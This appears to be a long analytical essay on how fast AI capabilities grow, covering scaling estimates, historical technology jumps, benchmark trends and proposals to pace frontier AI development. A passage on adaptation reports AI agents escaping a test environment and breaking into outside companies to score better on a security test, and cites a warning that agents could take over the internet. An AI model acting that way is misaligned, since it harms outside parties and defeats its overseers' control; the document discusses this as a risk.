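| 10 | 8 months | 4 times | 1.2 |
| 100 | 17 months | 17 times | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 25 months | 72 times | 3.6 |

In a profession of two million people, a rise of 1.2 standard deviations takes an average member to about 230,000th place. A rise of 2.4 takes them to about 16,000th, and 3.6 to about 320th. A system that starts two standard deviations above average, at about 50,000th place, would surpass the best person in the profession after a 1,000-fold gain. So a gain worth only two or three years of progress could take a system from useful to better than anyone, if it started at the right level.

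Greenblatt's evidence for the 1.2 figure is thin, and he says the error bars are huge. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. It scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, an American university entrance test, 1.2 higher on a law school entrance test and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. OpenAI's successive reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each gained about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics, with roughly ten times the compute each time. Exams like these compare a model with the people who take them, who aren't a random sample of any profession. Their scores are also weak evidence of how well a model does slower and messier work.

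Other evidence suggests much more ability per tenfold gain. People with brains 12% larger than average (one standard deviation) score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase is about twenty such steps, which would add 6 standard deviations, though Greenblatt gives reasons to lower this to 3 to 5, one being that a larger brain also takes more resources to run. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that about a hundredfold difference in effective compute spans the whole human range, from three standard deviations below average to three above, or 3 standard deviations per tenfold gain. The Go estimate above is 2 to 4. Greenblatt puts more weight on language models because he expects automated research to continue their trend, at least at first.

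If the true figure is 3, a tenfold gain raises ability more than a hundredfold gain does on Greenblatt's estimate, and one of Amodei's very large gains would be a jump in ability even though it is worth less than a year of progress. If the figure is 1.2, the same gain turns a good professional into a somewhat better one. The human scale also becomes doubtful near the top. Nobody knows what six standard deviations above the best researcher would mean in practice, or whether the extra ability would help much with work that depends on slow experiments.

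### An experiment at larger scale

Much of this uncertainty comes from the small size of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips from 2017. A direct test would train LSTMs, Transformers and mixture-of-experts models at several sizes up to at least 10²¹ FLOP, tuning each equally carefully. That is only a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs. If the MIT curves hold, an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP should do no better than a Transformer trained with a two-hundredth as much. If the gap is still around 30×, the advantage stopped growing soon after the sizes the experiments covered, and most of the 3,360× gain disappears.

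That would settle the dispute about the Transformer, but not whether other large gains also grow with scale. To find that out, researchers would need to repeat Patel and Han's comparison of training text and recipes at each size, add reasoning training at the end, and test both what the finished models can do and how well they predict text. A gain that keeps rising from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP would support the view that one new method could make an enormous difference on existing chips. If most gains level off or shrink, a large jump would have to come from something unlike any improvement in the experiments so far. The leading companies probably have much of this evidence already, because they test promising methods at several sizes before using them, but they have little reason to publish it.

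## How new methods have arrived in practice

Outsiders can check how suddenly earlier inventions and AI methods arrived, even though they can't see the leading companies' experiments. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is the broadest survey of inventions, and by 2020 it covered 38 trends in 21 areas of technology.

### A survey of past inventions

The researchers gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each one they chose a measure, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and worked out how many years early each new record came. Suppose a measure stands at 600, normally rises by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. A hundred years of normal progress took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

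Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. Some of these jumps may reflect only patchy data. Twelve trends had a century-sized jump that clearly broke with the earlier pattern. Ten events caused all of these clear jumps, from the Pyramid of Djoser to the first intercontinental missile. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years.

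That rate is closer to an upper limit than a typical figure, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. Even so, AI Impacts came to think that large jumps are more common than it had believed. When it argued that AI would probably progress smoothly, it had verified only about five jumps worth at least ten years of progress.

Many of the jumps were in things that few people were trying to maximise. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. In 1918, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, up from a previous known record of about one mile, but it was a poor weapon. Measures of a single product feature, such as size or height, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. This supports Christiano's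 argument that people who compete over something useful find the small improvements first.

Other jumps followed years of gradual progress. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed the best ocean liners reached six years later, but it could cover only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes' increasing speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first aeroplane to cross non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to roughly 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Anyone who had plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted this.

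The jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. For instance, after the 1987 discovery of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, the record temperature for such materials rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.4. AI Impacts calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

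### Explosives by weight and by price

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. Then in 1945 the United States built nuclear bombs about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It attributes the jump to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than directly to the chain reaction that Yudkowsky uses as his analogy.

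The first nuclear weapons don't seem to have brought a jump in explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. The same explosive energy cost about $16,800 from one more bomb of the 1945 type, and an average of about $111,000 across the first nine bombs, including development. The comparison somewhat favours TNT, since its price excludes the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on whatever people care about most.

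The idea for the atomic bomb came late, as in the jump that Shulman and Sandberg described. A few years earlier, most physicists had thought nuclear weapons impossible. Once governments took the possibility seriously, they considered the weapons worth a significant share of national income. About 90% of the cost went to building factories and producing nuclear material, which took years. An AI company with a new training method, by contrast, would already own most of the equipment it needed.

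The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers draw through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time if ships were growing exponentially. If they were growing faster than exponentially, as British warships seem to have been, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

### The Transformer

Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Researchers had been adding its main component, attention, to older networks since 2014. The Transformer kept attention and dropped most of the older networks' other parts. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, it beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, an improvement that few people outside the field had any reason to notice.

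OpenAI used the transformer design for its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google used it for BERT four months later. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 and GPT-3 in mid-2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than 10,000 times as much as the original transformer translation model. ChatGPT, which introduced the technology to most of the public, came out in November 2022, more than five years after the transformer paper.

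A shortage of chips explains only part of the delay. In October 2017, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that by OpenAI's estimate took about half as much compute to train as GPT-3. Most of that compute went on practice games, which are easier to spread over many chips than the training of one huge network, but Google could probably still have attempted something like GPT-3 well before 2020, so there was a hardware overhang. But nobody knew that a giant text predictor would be worth millions of dollars. Each model gave its developer a reason to pay for the next, and using up the overhang took three years instead of one training run.

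People who expect jumps can fairly reply that companies now have larger clusters and have since learned that a method which improves with scale is worth a large training run. Reasoning models were the first big test of whether companies would move faster.

### Reasoning models

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a system called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters later connected Q* to the project behind o1. OpenAI released the first two o1 models on 12 September 2024. That is ten months from prototype to product, compared with three years from the Transformer to GPT-3.

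The Epoch Capabilities Index gives an idea of how large the step was. Epoch AI built the index from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. These scores come from the version that Epoch AI used in September 2026:

| Model | Developer | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best before o1) | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 |
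| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 141.8 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 |

The best models without reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year. When o1-mini came out, it was about 4 points above that trend, or eight months ahead. The full o1 was about 8 points above, or sixteen months ahead. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company made R1 by giving reasoning training to the same underlying network as its V3 model, which scored 133.1. That training added 6.6 points, about a year of progress at the old rate. This is a large gain for a single method, but AI Impacts counts only jumps equal to ten or more years of progress.

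DeepSeek, a Chinese company, passed OpenAI's first o1 models four months after their release and published its method along with the model's weights. Google and Anthropic had reasoning models on sale or in public testing by February 2025. OpenAI had kept its prototype private for longer than rivals took to match the released product, although some of them were probably already working on similar ideas.

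Since September 2024, the record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, more than twice as fast as before. By November 2026, the new trend was about 22 points above where the old one would have been. The initial jump accounts for only about 5 of those points, and the faster growth for the rest. Reasoning training may not explain all of the faster growth, since companies also spent more on compute. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and found a smaller speedup, from 8 points a year to 15.

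### The curves in late 2026

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That trend predicted about 168, and Epoch AI's 90% range was 164 to 174, so the model was about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days.

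Part of the gap may exist because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but the newsletter gave it 169. If Fable 5.2's score had shifted by the same 3 points, the model would be less than three months ahead of the September trend.

METR's time horizons show a steeper rise. In March 2025, METR found that the best model's time horizon was roughly an hour and that the record had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

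As with the *Great Eastern*, the number of years of progress a jump represents depends heavily on the choice of curve. At the earlier pace, a model's time horizon would have grown from half an hour to an hour in the seven months before March 2025. The later rise to 27 hours took 20 months. It amounts to 30 years of progress if the horizon was expected to keep adding half an hour every seven months, but less than three years if it was expected to keep doubling. Doubling is a much more sensible assumption for a quantity that has been growing exponentially. Either way, the rise came through many separate models.

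### Why one test can leap

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a test of how efficiently an AI system learns to handle unfamiliar interactive environments, such as small games without instructions. People could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

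On a chart of this test alone, AI seems to go from helpless to expert in eight months, but the Epoch Capabilities Index rose only about 15 points over that time. The index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty:

**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (capability − difficulty)))**

The number *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A difficulty of 170.5 and an *a* of 0.38 roughly reproduce the best scores of March and November. (These values are fitted to just those two points, for illustration.)

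| Capability | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| 158 | 1% |
| 162 | 4% |
| 166 | 15% |
| 170 | 45% |
| 174 | 79% |
| 178 | 95% |

Each row adds 4 points of capability, or about three and a half months at the recent pace. The first step adds 3 percentage points to the score, and the step from 170 to 174 adds 34. The score on a test therefore stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly, and then flattens near 100%, even if capability grows at a constant rate. Scores on different tests rise at different times, so an index that combines dozens of tests is much smoother than any single test.

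Astra's score rose by 30 percentage points when the testers changed the setup but kept the same model. Someone who compared an old model in a poor setup with a new one in a good setup could therefore see a jump that had little to do with training.

A smooth index can also hide a real jump, because if a model gets nearly everything right, its score doesn't measure how well it would do on harder questions. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, most of the available benchmarks were too easy for it. A model years ahead of its rivals might therefore look only months ahead until somebody wrote harder tests.

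### Claude Mythos

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's technical report. Anthropic published the full report on 7 April. In it, Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend on the company's own version of the Epoch index, which adds internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the results, puts Anthropic's two-month gain at more than eight months of ordinary progress in its title, but at half a year in its introduction.

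Anthropic compared the rate of improvement before and after a chosen date, and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date. The range is wide partly because one good model raises the measured rate more over a short period. If progress normally runs at 14 points a year and a new model comes out 4 points above the trend, the gain over two months is 6.3 points instead of 2.3, so progress looks 2.7 times as fast. Over six months, the gain is 11 points instead of 7, so progress looks 1.6 times as fast.

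Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research. The people responsible told the company in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic withheld the details because they could help competitors, though it told outside reviewers more. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times that boost. Several early reports that the model had made a major discovery on its own turned out to be exaggerated.

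If Anthropic's explanation is right, better methods recently put Mythos Preview ahead of the trend, by months rather than years. Anthropic's next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back within about a point of the earlier trend. METR later found that Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI, but that finding covers a longer period and newer models.

The lead was somewhat larger in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws.

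The evidence for a sudden jump in the ability to find new flaws is weaker. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 262% above the 2025 level, but companies had also begun to spend far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data.

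### How secrecy turns steady progress into a surprise

Surprises come when the delay between finishing a model and releasing it changes. If a company improves its models by 14 points a year and always releases them six months late, the public sees the same curve half a year later, with no sudden jump. But suppose the company stops releasing models for a year and then releases its newest one as soon as it is finished. The public gets the 14 points gained during that year plus the 7 points it was already behind. That total of 21 points is eighteen months of progress in one day, even though the company's models improved at a steady rate throughout.

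Rivals limit this effect, because the public compares a new model with the best one already available from any company. A secretive company can therefore surprise the public only by as much as its new model beats its rivals' released models. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, which leaves out Mythos Preview, the spring of 2026 looks ordinary. GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April about a point and a half above the trend, and Claude Fable 5 came out in June within a point of it.

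Secrecy can also make a real jump look gradual, because a company that found a very large improvement might sell weaker versions first to save money or avoid attention. Outsiders would need regular access to unreleased models to detect the jump. METR had some of this access at Anthropic in 2026, but could not publish most of its key evidence.

### What a large jump would look like

A ten-year jump would be unmistakable on the Epoch index. At 14 points a year, it would add 140 points, while GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Fable 5.2 are only 48 points apart. Even a three-year jump would add 42 points in a single release. The largest gain between consecutive records since GPT-4 appears to be o1-mini's 6.6 points.

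If one new method caused a jump in capability, the model should improve on many unrelated tests at once. Other companies should stay far behind until they learn the method, then catch up within about one training run, as they did with reasoning models. The company that found the method might also have far fewer chips than its rivals.

The lack of such an event counts more against the jump view if its supporters expect jumps often. Suppose AI has had no ten-year jump on a broad measure in the 14 years since AlexNet in 2012. If such jumps had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 14 years would be only 23% (0.9¹⁴). With a yearly chance of 2%, it would be 75%, and at AI Impacts' historical rate of 0.1%, about 99%. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence against frequent jumps, but it does little to show whether jumps are rare or almost never happen.

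It is even weaker evidence against Byrnes, who expects language models to improve without large jumps until somebody finds a different kind of algorithm. An index of the best available models would show little sign of that algorithm until it overtook them, just as the Atlantic speed record showed no sign of aeroplanes before 1919. To test his forecast, researchers would have to plot the new approach separately, from its first poor results, and measure how long it took to catch up.

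## The case that slower growth gives people time to adapt

A new law, a retraining course or a repair to faulty software takes time, and faster progress in AI doesn't necessarily get it done any sooner. People who want AI to progress more slowly usually start from this point. Their argument works the same way whether capability arrives in one jump or in a long series of small steps, and it has four premises:

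1. People and institutions need time to respond to a new AI capability.
2. They can shorten only part of that time, even with AI's help.
3. Harm grows with the gap between what AI can do and what people have prepared for.
4. When AI improves more slowly, a smaller gap opens during each response.

If all four premises are true, the same capabilities do less harm when they arrive more slowly. Hardly anyone disputes the first, and the fourth is simple arithmetic. The second and third are harder to establish.

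Some responses to AI take much longer than others. A software company can often repair a known security flaw within weeks, while a school needs most of a year to test a policy. A legislature may need two years to pass a law, and a worker who trains for a new profession may need four. Safety researchers have to study a model's bad behaviour before they can correct it, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) describes an "adaptation-speed problem", in which AI enters people's work faster than organisations can change how they arrange and govern that work.

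### How far capability moves during a response

If capability doubles at regular intervals, the arithmetic is

**growth during a response = 2^(adaptation lag ÷ doubling time)**

Suppose a law takes two years. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the pace that METR reported in November 2026 for the length of tasks AI systems can do, it rises about 100-fold before the law is ready. If it doubles once a year, it rises fourfold. The lags in this table are round numbers for illustration:

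| Response | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security repair (1 month) | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Product trial (6 months) | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Law (2 years) | 100 times | 11 times | 4 times |
| Degree (4 years) | 10,000 times | 120 times | 16 times |

Slower growth helps enormously when people's response takes as long as a four-year degree, but matters little for a one-month repair. If each doubling takes twice as long, the growth over the same response time falls to its square root, so a 100-fold increase becomes tenfold.

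The formula depends only on the ratio of the two times, so a country gains as much from passing laws twice as fast as from AI progressing half as fast.

A system that can do tasks 100 times as long isn't necessarily 100 times as dangerous. Perhaps each doubling of task length adds about the same amount of harm. In that case, the example of the two-year law involves 6.7 doublings at the faster pace and two at the slower one, so the faster pace adds 3.3 times as much harm instead of 25 times. The third premise still holds, but slowing down helps much less.

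Slowing growth may also stop helping past some point. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous four doublings after the first clear warning, and a law takes two years to prepare after that warning. The law is ready in time if each doubling takes at least six months. Slowing growth further would only add a margin for delays. Other dangers would have different thresholds, so a general slowdown would help with some and not others.

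### Which delays AI can shorten

AI could speed up the responses too. Suppose research and drafting take up half of the two years and AI makes them ten times as fast, while hearings, negotiations and votes still take a year. The law then takes about 13 months, so capability rises 13-fold in that time, instead of 100-fold over two years. Even if AI did the research and drafting instantly, the other steps would still take a year, long enough for capability to rise tenfold.

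Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced himself to economists and officials at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026 by saying that there was one of him, and that he had needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give his speech. In the published text (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*), he expects AI to speed up all of science and make the coming years confusing and disorienting. Nobody can copy an experienced judge or regulator the way a company can copy a trained model in hours.

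William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed version of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They imagine the discoveries and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first moon landing comes in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

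The danger comes from speeding up technology without speeding up people. If technology advanced ten times as fast and people also thought and acted ten times as fast, history would just go by more quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare speeding up technology alone to a century with the usual amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think that once AI can do researchers' work, a century of technological progress will more likely than not happen in a decade. Their simple model requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, and they raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments and equipment shortages. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold, which is 1,000 times the higher requirement. The conclusion is still very uncertain, because nobody knows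 how much extra thinking can make up for experiments that take years.

Such a decade could bring cures and great wealth, and AI advisers could help people make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't say it would be worse than an ordinary decade. But some decisions will come before anyone has AI advisers they can trust, and some agreements, such as how to share power, may be possible only while nobody yet knows who will come out ahead. They therefore want governments to start preparing early. Like a slowdown, an early start leaves more time to prepare a response before people need it.

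Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring how much change people would have to absorb by how many years of progress physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robots will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields. One year of progress means the average annual progress over the past 20 years.

On the fastest view, AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman, then develops centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On a slower view, AI also has to automate factories and chip production, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many people who worry little about AI expect each year to keep bringing about one year's worth of progress. One of them, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, expects the pace to remain limited by the need for people to do the parts of a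 job that are hard to specify.

A safety standard that takes three years to write has to cover three years of new technology at the usual pace of progress, 30 years' worth if progress is ten times faster, and 300 years' worth if it is a hundred times faster. Cotra would gladly slow AI down if that gave people a year or two with the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200. If the sceptics are right, people will have much less to adapt to, and most of the reason to slow down disappears.

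### How trial and error does the work

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of availability. Restricting what a model can do, or who can use it, is a different approach. Adaptation assumes that the capability is already out in the world, and it can work at three points. In the case of criminals who use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, for example:

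- **Avoidance:** Companies make staff contact details harder to find, and courts punish offenders, so fewer criminals try.
- **Defence:** Staff training and warning software stop the emails from working.
- **Remedy:** A company that has planted false documents on its servers loses less when a thief gets in.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle: people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the result. Pedestrian deaths on British roads rose, then fell partly because people responded in this way, with speed limits and safety campaigns. But societies took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely known, so much of the delay came from a failure to use existing knowledge. Slower growth in AI would give people more time to adapt but wouldn't ensure that they used it.

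Whether the cycle can keep up depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose each round takes a year and halves the harm the technology would otherwise do, and that potential harm grows in proportion to capability. If capability doubles every two years, harm falls by about 30% per round. If it doubles every year, harm stays level. If it doubles every 3.6 months, harm grows about fivefold per round even though every fix works.

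People also need to survive their errors to learn from them. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harm could be permanent even if people stop its cause fairly soon. Gradual growth helps because a weaker system may cause a smaller accident first. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the accident was a useful warning, but a response that takes two years would come too late.

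Defenders can gain time without any slowdown in research. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gives a few users access to a system before everyone else. In computer security, the first users could be the people who maintain important software, who could fix its flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them. If most organisations take three months to install fixes, a three-month head start is far more useful than a three-week one.

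The head start can't last indefinitely, because the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Regulators might be able to supervise a handful of rich companies, but probably not everyone who can spend $1 million. Bernardi and colleagues therefore think adaptation will be necessary even where controls on developers work well at first.

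Nobody has good measurements of how quickly a society can go through the cycle. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) outlines how researchers might get them. They would choose an outcome, such as recovery from a particular shock, then identify and measure the capacities that probably affect it. Until someone does this, any calculation has to use educated guesses for the lags.

### Workers who lose their jobs

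In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others signed a statement, "We Must Act Now", to warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting large productivity gains from AI, told *AI & Tech Brief* that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, 2026).

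The speed of such a change can matter as much as its size. Suppose the economy can find new work for 2% of the workforce each year. If AI displaces 10% of workers evenly over ten years, only 1% need new work each year, and everyone finds another job fairly quickly. If the same 10% lose their jobs within two years, 6% of the workforce is looking for work at the end of the second year, and finding them all jobs takes three more years. On average, each displaced worker waits a year and a half.

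Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2022) explains why companies left to themselves may automate too fast. A company compares the cost of a machine with the profits it will bring over many years. A worker who loses a job to the machine may eventually earn a good wage again, but has to pay the rent while retraining and usually can't borrow against future wages. Income during those years is therefore worth more to the worker than the company's calculation allows for. Beraja and Zorzi show that a government that can't fully cover these losses can improve efficiency by taxing automation to slow it while workers change jobs, even if the government has no wish to redistribute income.

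The case for slowing automation would be weaker if the government could lend to displaced workers or pay them generously until they found new work. The model also assumes that displaced workers can move to other jobs. Someone who spends two years learning a job gains little if AI can do that job by the end of them. Slower growth would keep new skills useful for longer, but if AI eventually did nearly all work, people would need another source of income, however slowly the change came.

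Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar find in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that economies adjust slowly when a new technology needs skills very different from those used elsewhere. Older workers mostly stay in their old kind of work, and the economy changes as young people train for the new kind. This adjustment can take a generation. The finding strongly supports the premise that some lags are long, but it also means that delaying AI by a year or two would do little for an experienced worker whose skills had lost their value.

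### How adaptation has gone so far

Software engineering was one of the first professions in which AI could do the central task. According to Narayanan, many companies have roughly reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code, but they still need their engineers and release software only moderately faster than before. Many people had expected engineers to be obsolete by this point.

This transition has been fairly mild, even though AI was improving very quickly. Workers have to adapt to changes in their jobs, and so far jobs have changed much more slowly than the models. But companies still need engineers because AI can't yet do every part of the job, and the faster AI improves, the less time engineers have to prepare for when it can.

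Schools have had more trouble finding a response. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers all pupils.

It is hard to get good evidence about what helps pupils learn while AI changes so fast. A study that takes two years from the first lesson to publication describes a model that nobody uses any more. A ban gives a district time, which is useful if researchers spend it on trials. They could start by comparing New York, where the ban leaves out high schools, with Los Angeles, where it includes them.

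Governments can also build trials into their rules. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision after it is made. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

If such a trial finds no serious problems in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% range). With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream but not for heart medicine, which would need many thousands of patients and much more time. These figures also apply only if the system stays the same during the trial. If the company installs a new model after patient 400, regulators have to decide whether to restart the trial, and the faster AI improves, the more often they will face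 that choice.

People can also prepare before a capability arrives, but only if they expect it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years if the length of tasks it could do kept doubling about every seven months. The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months. At that pace, going from one-hour tasks to month-long ones (about 170 working hours) takes a little over two years instead of a little over four. A government that planned around the older trend would have started preparing too late.

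Slower growth makes this kind of mistake less harmful. Suppose forecasters expect capability to double every seven months, but it doubles every 3.6 months. After two years, capability has grown 100-fold instead of the expected 11-fold, so the forecast is too low by a factor of nine. If they expect a doubling every 24 months and make the same proportional error, the true doubling time is a little over 12 months. After two years, capability has grown nearly fourfold instead of twofold, so the forecast is too low by less than a factor of two.

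### Proposals to slow growth on purpose

By mid-2026, some AI developers were themselves arguing that society needed time to adapt. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause frontier model development so that society could keep up, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). After the July break-ins, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios.

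On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints it with 1,224 signatures. It says society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Only about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed on the first day, but they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

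Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the admission that society might need time but criticised how the letter proposed to use that time. The letter mentions security measures and stronger oversight, and Soares thinks neither would hold back an AI that had improved itself far beyond human ability. If he is right, no adaptation would work against some dangers, and extra time helps only if people use it to decide not to build such a system.

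Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes pacing from pausing. A pause stops progress and later restarts it, perhaps in worse conditions. Pacing means going faster when security and institutions are ready and slower when they aren't. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares this to "flattening the curve". The ten-year transition in the example of displaced workers does this, since the same total number of workers is displaced but no queue forms. Leicht complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice.

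In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains why he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He argues that models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models good enough to learn from. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if researchers spent it on making AI safe. By this reasoning, extra time is more useful later in AI development, provided that it doesn't come too late.

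In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a general pause and proposed a law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or further training
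- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's
- a waiting period before a company uses a much more capable model to help build the next one
- limits on capability that a company could pass only with matching gains in safety and security

According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. That could speed up trial and error, because several states could test different rules at the same time.

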